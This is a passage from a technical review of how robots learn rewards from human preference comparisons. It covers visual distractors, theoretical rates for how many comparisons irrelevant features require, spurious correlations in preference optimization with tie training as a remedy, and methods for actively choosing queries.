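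In images, even independent noise can be difficult. Of the six backgrounds that Luo and colleagues tried, random values in every background pixel were the hardest, while gray natural videos were not much harder than a clean background. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, got a different result with encoders that learn to predict the next part of a video without any reward. Noise that changed in every frame did little extra harm, but a pattern that stayed fixed within each video dominated the embedding, and adding more videos didn't help. They trained the encoder to distinguish the correct continuation from frames of other videos, and the fixed pattern made this easy. When the alternatives came from the same video, the pattern no longer helped, and the encoder recovered the motion.

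A block's color is fixed within most videos, which matters for robots whose encoders learn from unlabeled video before anyone ranks anything. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* that distractors that persist over time, such as people walking past, can make this kind of pretraining exponentially harder. In their experiments, a method that was also given the robot's actions kept working.

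Learning from images may also take more labels at the start. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used 150 answered queries to start the reward model for images and eight to start the one for state vectors. The researchers chose these numbers to suit the larger network and didn't look for the minimum, so the ratio of 19 is only a rough indication of how many more labels images need.

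### Counting distractors in camera images

Recent experiments have varied the number of distractors in images, though without preference labels. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added colored rectangles that move along the edges of the picture without covering the task. Their robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts how the embedding will change after each action. CF-JEPA divides the embedding into a part the robot's actions affect and a part they don't, and plans with only the first.

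On a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, CF-JEPA's success rate fell from 87% with two rectangles to 57% with 64. A similar model without the division fell from 86% to 27%, and some of its training runs failed completely. On a navigation task, CF-JEPA succeeded 94% of the time with 16 rectangles and 82% with 32. On a task where a simulated robot moves a cube, the success rate stayed at 70% or more even with 128 rectangles. This is weak evidence about vision, because the robot could do the task with the camera pointing away from it.

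How much distractors hurt performance depends on more than their number. On a task with a thin two-joint arm, just two rectangles reduced the undivided model to 10% success, while CF-JEPA reached 48%. Separating the part of the embedding that the robot's actions affect wouldn't exclude everything a person considers irrelevant. A cube the robot can push would belong to that part even if the person doesn't care where the cube ends up.

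Everyday objects are harder to ignore than rectangles at the edge of the picture. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added between one and 12 household objects to simulated scenes and tested large pretrained models that control robots from images and instructions. Averaged across scenes with different numbers of objects, the best model's success rate fell from 74% to 48%, and another model's fell from 59% to 24%. Some failures happened because the model confused the target with a similar object, such as picking up a screwdriver instead of a spoon.

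*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) breaks such results down by the number of objects near the target. The success rate fell almost steadily as that number rose, and with five or more objects it was less than half the rate with none. Almost the entire drop in crowded scenes came from reaching for or grasping the wrong object.

Preference learning from images has been tested more narrowly. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports strong performance under changed lighting, altered appearance and moving backgrounds, but the researchers varied the kind of distraction, not the number. To measure how the number of comparisons needed grows, researchers would have to add distractors to the images one at a time and find the fewest comparisons that restore the original performance at each step. The distractors should include some objects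 that the robot can move and some whose color correlates with success, since Hwang and colleagues found that a single correlated color was enough to make a reward model fail.

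## How the number grows with irrelevant features, in theory

Adding distractors to a robot's input lowers its performance, but no robot experiment has measured how many extra comparisons each distractor requires. Statistical theory gives rates for how the number of comparisons grows in a simplified robot that has a fixed encoder and a reward equal to a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. The rate depends mostly on how many features the person's preference could involve.

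### Counting false explanations

Suppose a robot may meet $m$ distractors, each with two values, such as red or green. The two videos in every pair differ in all of them, at random and independently of what the person wants, and the person never makes a mistake. Each distractor then offers two false explanations of the answers, such as "prefers red" and "prefers green", which makes $2m$ in total. A false explanation agrees with any one answer half the time, so it survives $n$ comparisons with probability $1/2^n$. The chance that at least one of them survives is at most $2m/2^n$, and this is 5% or less when

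$$n \geq \log_2 \frac{2m}{0.05}$$

With 10 distractors, the right-hand side is log₂ 400, or 8.6, so nine comparisons are enough. With 1,000 distractors, 16 comparisons are enough, and at seven seconds each they take less than two minutes. Doubling the number of distractors adds one comparison.

The number of comparisons needed rises if the distractors seldom vary. When each distractor differs in only a fifth of the pairs, a comparison has a 10% chance of contradicting a given false explanation, so ruling out 10 distractors takes 57 comparisons instead of nine.

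More complicated explanations also take more comparisons to rule out. If the person might be following the majority of any three of the 1,000 distractors, there are about 1.3 billion possible rules, and the same calculation gives 35 comparisons. If the reward can be any weighted sum of all 1,000 distractors, 16 comparisons rule out very little, because fitting 16 answers means solving 16 equations with 1,000 unknown weights. A solution exists whenever the 16 lists of differences are linearly independent. A reward made entirely of distractors could fit up to 1,000 answers this way, so the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of distractors.

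### Linear and logarithmic growth

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, analyzed both kinds of growth for people who sometimes make mistakes. In their model, the encoder describes each option by a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, called features. (Here $d$ is a count, not a distance.) The true reward is $\theta^* \cdot x$, which multiplies each feature by its weight in the list $\theta^*$ and adds the results. The person compares $n$ pairs and answers according to a model such as Bradley-Terry, and an algorithm uses the answers to estimate the weights as $\hat\theta$. If $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the two options in pair $i$, the error is

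$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( (\hat\theta - \theta^*) \cdot (x_i - x'_i) \big)^2$$

This is the average squared mistake in the difference between two rewards, taken over the pairs that the person judged.

If all $d$ features may matter, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to $d/n$, because the answers have to determine $d$ separate weights and each contributes an error of roughly $1/n$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the standard Bradley-Terry fit achieves this rate.

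If at most $k$ of the weights differ from zero, Yao and colleagues showed that the best rate is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{n} \log \frac{d}{k}$$

The logarithm arises because we don't know which $k$ features matter. The method that achieves this rate fits a separate reward to every possible set of $k$ features and keeps the one that best matches the answers. With more sets, a wrong one is more likely to fit well by luck. As with the false explanations above, the number of comparisons needed to prevent this grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is roughly $k \log(d/k)$.

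The table covers the case where four features matter. Its last two columns give the number of comparisons needed for a fixed error, relative to the number needed with 32 features.

| Features | Possible sets of four | Bits needed to identify the set | Growth at the linear rate | Growth at the sparse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35,960 | 15.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 2.8 billion | 31.4 | 16 | 2.3 |
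| 2,048 | 731 billion | 39.4 | 64 | 3 |

Going from 32 to 2,048 features multiplies the linear requirement by 64 and the sparse one by log 512 / log 8 = 3. If 100 comparisons were enough for 32 features, a method with the linear rate would need 6,400 for 2,048 features, and one with the sparse rate would need 300.

### Why the rates don't give a budget

The starting figure of 100 is invented. The theory gives rates at which the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of irrelevant features, but these rates omit constants that nobody has measured for a robot.

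Yao and colleagues do prove an explicit upper limit for the method that tries every set. With probability $1 - \delta$, its error is at most

$$\frac{24\,\omega^2 \sigma^2}{\gamma^2} \cdot \frac{k \ln(d/k) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the answers, and $\omega$ and $\gamma$ describe the slope and curvature of the model that turns rewards into choices. Yao and colleagues give $\omega = 0.73$ and $\gamma = 0.10$ for a Bradley-Terry model in which two rewards differ by at most 1. With $\sigma = 1$, four relevant features out of 32 and 95% confidence, the limit on the error is about 14,500 divided by $n$. The error can never exceed 4 in this setting, so the limit is informative only above about 3,600 comparisons. With 2,048 features instead of 32, it is informative only above about 8,900.

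Those numbers depend more on the method of proof than on how hard the problem is. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error, which in the 32-feature example is more than 100,000 times smaller than the upper limit. The true requirement could be almost anywhere between the numbers of comparisons these two limits imply, so the theory neither supports nor contradicts RAPL's results with 25 to 150 rankings.

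The lower limit also depends on how many independent directions the comparisons cover. The $\log(d/k)$ factor requires pairs that differ in $d$ independent directions, which takes at least $d$ comparisons. With 512 features but only 150 comparisons, the pairs cover at most 150 directions, so the lower limit depends on 150 instead of 512.

### A penalty that removes features

Fitting a separate reward to each of 731 billion sets of features is impractical. A standard alternative, ℓ1 regularization, fits all the weights at once and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values:

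$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\theta_j|$$

This pulls every weight toward zero with the same strength $\lambda$, however small the weight is. A weight moves away from zero only if the answers pull it harder than that. The answers exert some pull even on an irrelevant feature's weight, because the feature happens to agree with a few more of them than it should. The strongest such pull among $d$ irrelevant features is typically proportional to $\sqrt{\log d / n}$, so Yao and colleagues set $\lambda$ in proportion to that.

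The guaranteed error of this method is proportional to $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If the data meet a "restricted eigenvalue condition", the guaranteed error improves to $k \log d / n$, and halving it takes only twice as many. Roughly, the condition requires that any change to the weights concentrated on a few features noticeably changes the predicted differences between the rewards of compared options. It fails if, for example, one feature nearly duplicates another.

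The faster rate has a drawback that its formula doesn't show, because $\gamma$ can shrink as features are added. The condition implies that each feature's squared difference averages at least ½ across the pairs, so with 2,048 features at least one pair's difference vector must have a length of at least 32. Yao and colleagues treat the maximum length as a fixed constant, but $\gamma$ shrinks very quickly as that length grows, unless the weights shrink or the answers become noisier. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable assumption, limiting the size of each feature and the sum of the absolute weights so that the rewards stay moderate however many irrelevant features there are.

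Liu and colleagues also prove that the penalty gives every irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero with high probability, under conditions that include a limit on how well the relevant features can predict the irrelevant ones. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 features, of which 30 or 50 mattered, and about 4,900 to 60,000 comparisons. The method almost never kept an irrelevant feature, but whether it kept all the relevant ones depended on how large their weights were. With too few comparisons, a strict penalty therefore tends to remove features the person cares about, and a test that checks only whether distractors were removed would not detect this.

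Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward of this kind is the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, applied to the differences between options. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that the number of examples logistic regression needs with an ℓ1 penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. In one experiment, Ng used 100 examples and a single relevant feature, and raised the total number of features to 1,000. The error stayed very low with the ℓ1 penalty, but quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing, with a penalty on squared weights.

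### When color and shape always coincide

All these rates describe the error on pairs like the ones the person judged. A reward can have zero error on those pairs and still be wrong about others.

Describe each object by two numbers, (shape, color), where a rectangle is 1 and a cube is 0, and red is 1 and green is 0. Suppose every query compares a red rectangle, (1, 1), with a green cube, (0, 0). The difference is always (1, 1), so a reward with weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ gives the rectangle an advantage of

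$$w_s \cdot 1 + w_c \cdot 1 = w_s + w_c$$

The shape reward (1, 0) and the color reward (0, 1) both give the red rectangle an advantage of 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model both predict that the person will choose it 73% of the time. They assign the same probability to every possible set of answers, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish them. The same is true of any weights that add up to 1, including (2, −1), which rewards green.

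Now the robot has to choose between a green rectangle, (1, 0), and a red cube, (0, 1). The shape reward is higher for the rectangle by 1, and the color reward is higher for the cube by 1. If the true reward is the shape reward, the color reward has an error of zero on the queries but a squared error of 4 on this pair.

| Pair | Shape reward's advantage for the rectangle | Color reward's advantage for the rectangle | Squared error of the color reward |
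|---|---|---|---|
| Red rectangle and green cube (all queries) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green rectangle and red cube (after training) | 1 | −1 | 4 |

A distractor that never varies is also undetermined, because its weight drops out of the difference between the rewards.

Liu and colleagues give the general rule. If at most $k$ features matter, the comparisons can determine the weights only when every set of $2k$ features varies in linearly independent ways across the pairs. The factor of two arises because two sets of weights may each use $k$ features, so their difference can involve up to $2k$. If some nonzero combination of those features is zero in every pair, two different sets of weights give identical predictions. With $k = 1$, for example, any two features must vary independently, so the condition fails if color always matches shape. Liu and colleagues also allow each item a value of its own,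 which makes the condition stricter.

Using an ℓ1 penalty to favor simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the penalty is the same for the shape reward, the color reward and any mixture of the two with positive weights. If the encoder responds twice as strongly to color, so that the difference becomes (1, 2), the reward that gives an advantage of 1 with the smallest penalty has a weight of ½ on color and zero on shape, the only feature that matters.

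### Partial correlation

Color and shape usually coincide in most pairs but not all. The useful pairs are those where they favor different options. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers two features that follow normal distributions with correlation $\rho$ and shows that they favor different options in a share of pairs equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The next table combines this with the count of false explanations to show how many comparisons rule out every single-distractor explanation with 95% confidence. It assumes that the person's preference depends on one feature, that every distractor has the same correlation with that feature, and that the answers contain no mistakes.

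| Correlation | Pairs where the features disagree | Comparisons, 10 distractors | Comparisons, 1,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 14 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 35 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 115 | 215 |
| 1 | 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Raising the correlation from zero to 0.99 increases the number of comparisons needed about 13-fold, while having 100 times as many distractors less than doubles it. Unless the person searches a pool for informative pairs, how color varies can matter much more than the number of distractors.

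Even when the answers rule out color as the whole explanation, training may still use it as part of one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculated the weights that training would reach with unlimited comparisons. They analyzed direct preference optimization, the method that RAPL's physical-arm experiment used for its last step, and simplified it by replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line. Apart from a scaling factor, the learned weights $\theta$ then satisfy

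$$\Sigma\,\theta = \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in features between the preferred option and the rejected one, and $\Sigma$ is the average product of each pair of those differences.

Suppose a person always chooses the option with the higher shape score. In half the pairs, the preferred option is ahead by 1 in shape and by 1 in redness. In the other half, it is ahead by 3 in shape, and the colors are the same. Then

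$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_s \\ w_c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the solution is $w_s = 1/3$ and $w_c = 2/3$. These weights give the preferred option an advantage of exactly 1 in both kinds of pair, which is what the simplified training aims for. Shape alone would have predicted every answer, but color gets twice the weight. If the robot later meets an option that is better by 1 in shape but less red by 1, its advantage is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot rejects it. More comparisons of the same kind don't change the averages, so they don't change the weights either.

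This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that the error shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, but the two analyses make different assumptions about the answers. In a Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are close, and how often they make mistakes shows how much a difference matters to them. If the person in the example answered that way, the preferred option would win less often in the first kind of pair than in the second, and the color weight would shrink toward zero. A person who never makes a mistake doesn't provide this information. Moya and colleagues say their result holds "generically", which allows exceptions, and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly are one.

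Moya and colleagues also saw the problem in a neural network, which doesn't satisfy the theory's assumptions. They trained it on comparisons in which the distractors correlated with the true value, then reversed the correlation. Their summary, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, reports that accuracy stayed around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. At seven seconds per comparison, a person would have needed about 250 hours to label the largest set.

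### Encoders that mix features

The theory assumes that the encoder is fixed and that training changes only the weights on its outputs. It also assumes that the preference depends on only a few of those outputs, which is a stronger requirement than depending on only a few things in the world.

If the encoder's only output for an object equals shape plus color in the notation above, a green rectangle and a red cube both get the value 1, so any reward computed from that output is the same for both.

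An encoder with enough outputs may capture the one property a person cares about but spread it across all 512 outputs. The right reward then needs 512 nonzero weights, so $k$ is 512 instead of 1, and the sparse rate is no better than the linear one.

Rotating all of an algorithm's inputs replaces each feature with a mixture of the original features. An algorithm is rotationally invariant if this doesn't change its predictions. Such an algorithm has no preference for a reward that depends on color alone over one that depends on a mixture of color and shape. Ng also proved that, in the worst case, the number of examples such an algorithm needs grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant features, even if only one feature matters. Neural networks trained with ordinary backpropagation from suitably random starting weights are rotationally invariant. RAPL's ranking formula has no penalty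 that favors using few of the 512 image features, so there is no reason to assume that the number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically.

Yao and colleagues tested sparsity on the mixed features of a real network. To build reward models for text, they froze a language model with 2,048 outputs and trained only the last layer on human preferences. The ℓ1 penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%, so some sparsity was useful. But on one dataset, the fitted reward used about 92 outputs (4.5%) after 800 comparisons and about 154 (7.5%) after 3,200. Part of this increase is expected because they weakened the penalty as the data grew. Still, both counts are far above $k = 4$, and there is no sign that the preference depended on a small, fixed set of outputs.

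Using several labelers could help separate mixed features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that an algorithm can recover the part of a representation that reflects the real preference if every labeler's judgment depends on all of that part and no distractor influences every labeler. The proof also requires the labelers to vary enough in other respects. It doesn't establish how many comparisons the recovery would take.

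### Distractors in the queries and new distractors

For distractors that vary in the queries, the number of comparisons can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of distractors. This requires that the person's preference depend on few of the encoder's outputs, that the training method favor rewards with this property, and that the distractors not be too strongly correlated with what the person wants. If either of the first two conditions fails, growth may be linear, so 64 times as many features could require 64 times as many comparisons.

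More comparisons don't help the encoder ignore a new distractor if that distractor never differs between the options in a query. Each training step changes the reward weights by a multiple of the feature differences between those options. If color never differs, a color weight that starts at 0.3 is still 0.3 after a million comparisons. An ℓ1 penalty would shrink it to zero, but only if color has its own encoder output.

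The same thing happens in an encoder's last layer if it uses straight-line distances. Training changes the layer's response only along directions in which the videos differed. If repainting a block shifts the image features in an entirely new direction, the embedding responds to the new color exactly as it did before training. If the new direction overlaps with an old one, the response may shrink or grow, depending on what the old direction meant to the person.

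*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring reliance on distractors by the average squared contribution they make to the difference between two rewards. This measure is zero when distractors never affect any comparison in the training distribution. A color that never varied there contributes nothing even if its weight is large, so measurements on the training data can't reveal that weight.

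The remedy is to vary the distractor while keeping everything that matters the same. In tie training, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add pairs of equally good options that differ in their distractors, and label the winner at random. A reward that favors either option is then wrong half the time, and the penalty for confident mistakes pushes the distractor's weight toward zero. In the earlier example, adding one such tie for every ordinary comparison changes the weight on shape from 1/3 to about 0.38 and the weight on color from 2/3 to about 0.21, and the robot then chooses correctly in the pair it got wrong. In the neural network experiment, making ties a quarter of the training set raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to around 70%, once the set had 32,000 pairs.

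Ties help more when the tied options differ a lot in their irrelevant details. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also trained a language model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as street numbers had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy was 64% without ties, 77% with ties that differed little in the irrelevant details and 87% with ties that differed a lot. For a robot, a suitable tie could be two videos of the same movement, rendered with different block colors. Nobody would have to compare the videos, but someone would have to know that color doesn't matter.

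A robot can also be cautious about features it has no evidence about. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which the standard method loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many comparisons it gets, because the queries cover some options poorly. Their alternative lowers an option's estimated reward according to how poorly the queries cover its features, and this method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. After training on red rectangles and green cubes, a cautious robot that could pick any object would pick a red rectangle, which the person likes. If it had to choose between a green rectangle and a red cube, caution wouldn't help, because the comparisons don't show which is better.

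## Choosing which comparisons to ask

RAPL's and SIRL's query budgets count queries chosen at random. Tian et al. and Bobu et al. both suggested active selection, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to pick the next query, as future work. Good selection could lower both budgets, but it can only choose among scenes that have been recorded.

### Two rival encoders

Suppose two encoders, one relying on shape and the other on color, both fit every answer a person has given. Most of the rectangles in the pool are red, so the encoders predict the same answer for 95% of pairs. Random selection takes 20 queries on average to reach a pair on which they differ. A selector can compute both predictions for every pair without asking anyone, then show the person a pair on which the predictions differ. If the person makes no mistake, that one answer distinguishes the encoders.

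| Pairs on which the encoders disagree | Random queries, on average | Random queries for a 95% chance | Selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1 |
| 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Selection saves the most queries when color and shape nearly always coincide. If color varied independently of shape, half the pairs would distinguish the encoders, and a selector would save only one query on average. The time saved may also be modest, since 59 random queries take about seven minutes at seven seconds per comparison.

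### Volume removal and information gain

A practical method for choosing comparisons has to consider many possible rewards and allow for mistaken answers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule called volume removal and tested it on simulated driving. The algorithm keeps a large set of candidate reward weights, each with a score. After each answer, it multiplies every candidate's score by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The volume removed is the total drop in the scores.

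Let $p_w$ be the probability that the person chooses video A if their reward weights are $w$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_w$ over the candidates. The person chooses A with probability $\bar p$, which removes a share $1 - \bar p$ of the volume, and chooses B with probability $1 - \bar p$, which removes a share $\bar p$. The expected volume removed is therefore

$$V = 2\,\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)$$

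This is largest when $\bar p$ is 0.5, so the rule picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. Sadigh and colleagues' robot also computed new movements for its queries instead of choosing from recordings. It learned faster than methods that lacked either feature.

An answer can be hard to predict because the candidates disagree or because the person has no preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same video twice maximizes the volume removed, although the answer reveals nothing. Volume removal can also favor pairs of nearly identical videos. If a robot's best speed could be anything from 0 to 10 meters per second, the rule may select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1, which few people could tell apart.

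Bıyık and colleagues instead maximize the expected information gain. With $h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$, the uncertainty of a two-way choice in bits, the gain is

$$I = h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[h(p_w)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, so it measures how hard the choice is for the person. The gain is high when the robot can't predict the answer but the person would find the choice easy.

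The next table applies both rules to the shape and color encoders, starting with equal confidence in each and using the Bradley-Terry model.

| Pair | Chance of A, by shape | Chance of A, by color | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same video twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Shape slightly favors A, color slightly favors B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| Shape strongly favors A, color strongly favors B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |
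| Same shape, and color strongly favors A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.26 bits |
| Both strongly favor A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 bits |

Volume removal can't distinguish between the first three pairs. One answer makes the robot 98% sure which encoder is right when shape and color conflict strongly, but reaching 95% takes about six answers on average when they conflict slightly.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with simulated people in four settings, including driving and a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. In all four, the robot learned faster with information gain, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes. In studies with 15 people in simulation and 12 with a physical Fetch, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier and, in the two simulated tasks, preferred the resulting behavior.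 *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports faster learning with information gain.

Bıyık has since said that choosing queries by information gain is ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods such as volume removal. We can't use this figure to estimate how many of RAPL's 150 rankings information gain would save, because RAPL's rankings were random and the figure doesn't compare information gain with random queries. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers also supplied the features and the rewards were weighted sums of them, so the robot didn't have to learn an encoder.

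### Locating videos in an embedding

We can also choose comparisons to learn the embedding itself. In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (2011), Jamieson and Nowak studied this problem for $n$ objects at unknown positions in $d$ dimensions, using questions of the form "is A closer to B or to C?" They wanted to find positions that give the right answer to every such question. Tian and colleagues define an aligned encoder in nearly the same way, as one that agrees with the person about which videos are closer in every possible triple.

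There are $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ possible questions, or 12,180 for 30 videos. Jamieson and Nowak proved that any method needs a number of answers at least proportional to

$$d\,n \log n$$

For 30 videos in two dimensions, this expression is about 294 with a base-2 logarithm. It omits a constant, so 294 isn't the actual number of questions to plan for. Choosing questions at random requires far more of them. The number needed is proportional to $n^3$, and nearly all the possible questions have to be asked.

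To see why, suppose we know the positions of all the videos but one. Each question about the last video corresponds to a boundary halfway between two of the others, and the answer shows which side the video is on. The boundaries divide the space into small regions, and the region containing the video has at least $d$ boundaries. To identify that region, random questions have to include the ones for all its boundaries. For a 50% chance of including $d$ particular questions, we need about 71% of all the questions when $d$ is 2 and 98% when $d$ is 32, the size of RAPL's embedding.

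Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm avoids most of this work by skipping questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. It checks whether each possible answer fits some arrangement of the objects consistent with the earlier answers, and requests a comparison only if both do. In simulations with up to 30 objects in one to three dimensions, it needed far fewer comparisons than a standard sorting method. Jamieson and Nowak conjectured, but did not prove, that the number it needs also grows in proportion to $dn \log n$.

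RAPL worked with 25 random rankings because its problem was easier. Its encoder was pretrained, and a robot can succeed without getting every close comparison right. The 2011 result also assumes perfect answers and a known number of dimensions. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) allows for randomly reversed answers, and *LORE* (2026) presents a method that infers the number of dimensions from the answers. Such a method would be useful for robots, since we rarely know how many features a person is considering.

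### Choosing clear queries

Selectors based on disagreement between models often pick pairs of movements that people can't judge. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using a scripted labeler that skips a query when the two movements have similar rewards. It compared the CLARIFY method with OPRL, which trains several reward models and asks about the pairs on which they disagree most. Across four simulated tasks, the labeler could answer 13% to 32% of OPRL's queries and 47% to 76% of CLARIFY's.

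CLARIFY learns a separate embedding just for choosing queries. Training pushes two movements apart in this embedding if the labeler clearly preferred one and pulls them together if the labeler skipped the pair. The algorithm then favors pairs at distances where clear answers have been common. Among those, it picks the ones on which its reward models disagree most.

The table shows success rates on two simulated tasks, turning a dial and sweeping an object into a hole.

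| Queries | Dial, CLARIFY | Dial, baseline | Sweep, CLARIFY | Sweep, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| 500 | 77.3% | 50.5% | 68.7% | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% | 57.3% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| 2,000 | 77.8% | 59.0% | 68.8% | 63.3% |

On the dial task, CLARIFY did as well with 100 queries as the baseline did with 2,000. On the sweeping task, it needed between 100 and 500 to match the baseline's 2,000. Mu and colleagues label the baseline as a plain reward model, but its average scores at 1,000 queries are identical to those they report elsewhere for OPRL, so the comparison may be with selection by disagreement.

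Clarity alone isn't a good criterion for choosing comparisons. When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, success with the dial fell from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the queries were too similar to one another.

CLARIFY was also compared with OPRL using human labelers on a simulated walking task, with 100 queries in each of three runs. People gave a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's queries, and 87% of those preferences matched the true reward. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%. If the errors are random, 100 queries carry at most about 28 bits of information with CLARIFY and 4 bits with OPRL. The trained robot's average score was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. Three runs are too few to determine the size of the advantage, but asking questions that people can answer seems to matter a great deal.

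### Feedback in words

A robot can also learn more from each query if people answer in words. In comparative language feedback, a person watches one movement and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove." *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that chooses which movement to show.

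Their system first learns to represent movements and sentences in the same space. If $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the embeddings of two movements and $\psi$ is the embedding of a sentence describing how B differs from A, training raises the probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

This makes the sentence point from A toward B. When a person later comments on a movement with embedding $\phi$, the system treats $\phi + \psi$ as an improved version and uses the Bradley-Terry model to train the reward to score it above $\phi$. It also assumes that the person mentioned the most important improvement, so it trains the reward to score $\phi + \psi$ above the results of other sentences the person could have used. The system chooses the next movement by estimating which one would produce the most informative comment.

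In two simulated settings, the learned rewards improved fastest with selected movements, more slowly with language feedback on random movements, and slowest with random comparisons. The researchers then ran studies in which a physical arm had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each study had ten people and used 20 queries per method.

| Comparison | Survey ratings | Ratings of the robot's behavior during learning | Time per query |
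|---|---|---|---|
| Language instead of comparisons, both random | 23.9% higher | significantly higher | 11.3% less |
| Selected instead of random movements, both with language | 8.3% higher | higher, but not significantly | not reported |

The evidence that language helps is stronger than the evidence that selection helps. Hirota and colleagues suggest that their pool was too small for selection to help much. It had only 32 movements, so 20 random queries could cover up to 63% of them, while the simulated tests drew 50 queries from hundreds of movements.

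If each query takes only 11.3% less time, most of the almost twofold speedup Bıyık reports for learning from language would have to come from needing fewer queries. The count of 20 leaves out the 321 recorded movements and 496 sentences used in preparation. Those sentences described the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon, and nothing in the training taught the system to ignore color.

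### Informative about the reward but not the distractor

These experiments measured how well the robot learned a reward or performed a task, not whether active selection helps a vision encoder exclude a distractor. Any reduction in the number of comparisons may not carry over to the encoder, because a query can be very informative about a reward without involving a distractor.

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to a person wanting fast or slow pushes, and a 5% probability to the person's choices depending on color instead of shape. If the person answers without mistakes, a question about speed provides 1 bit. A question that tests color against shape provides $h(0.05)$, or 0.29 bits. The selector therefore chooses the speed question first. If several other preferences are also uncertain, the selector could reach a limit of 20 queries before choosing a question about color.

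One remedy is to score queries only by what they reveal about color. Bıyık reports extending active selection to goals other than reducing uncertainty about the reward weights, and *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) discusses choosing similarity questions for what they reveal about the embedding. Either approach might help, but to score queries by color, someone must first name color as a possible distractor.

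A worse problem arises when the encoder already ignores something relevant. If it gives rectangles and cubes the same embedding, every reward built on that embedding predicts that the person is equally likely to choose pushing a rectangle or pushing a cube. The expected information gain is then zero, so the robot never asks the question that would reveal the mistake. A rule like CLARIFY's can fail in the same way, because it would treat the identical embeddings as a sign that the person can't choose.

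Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing similarity queries using the current estimate of which features matter, so that the queries improve along with the embedding. That could work well if the estimate is roughly right, but it could reinforce an early error.

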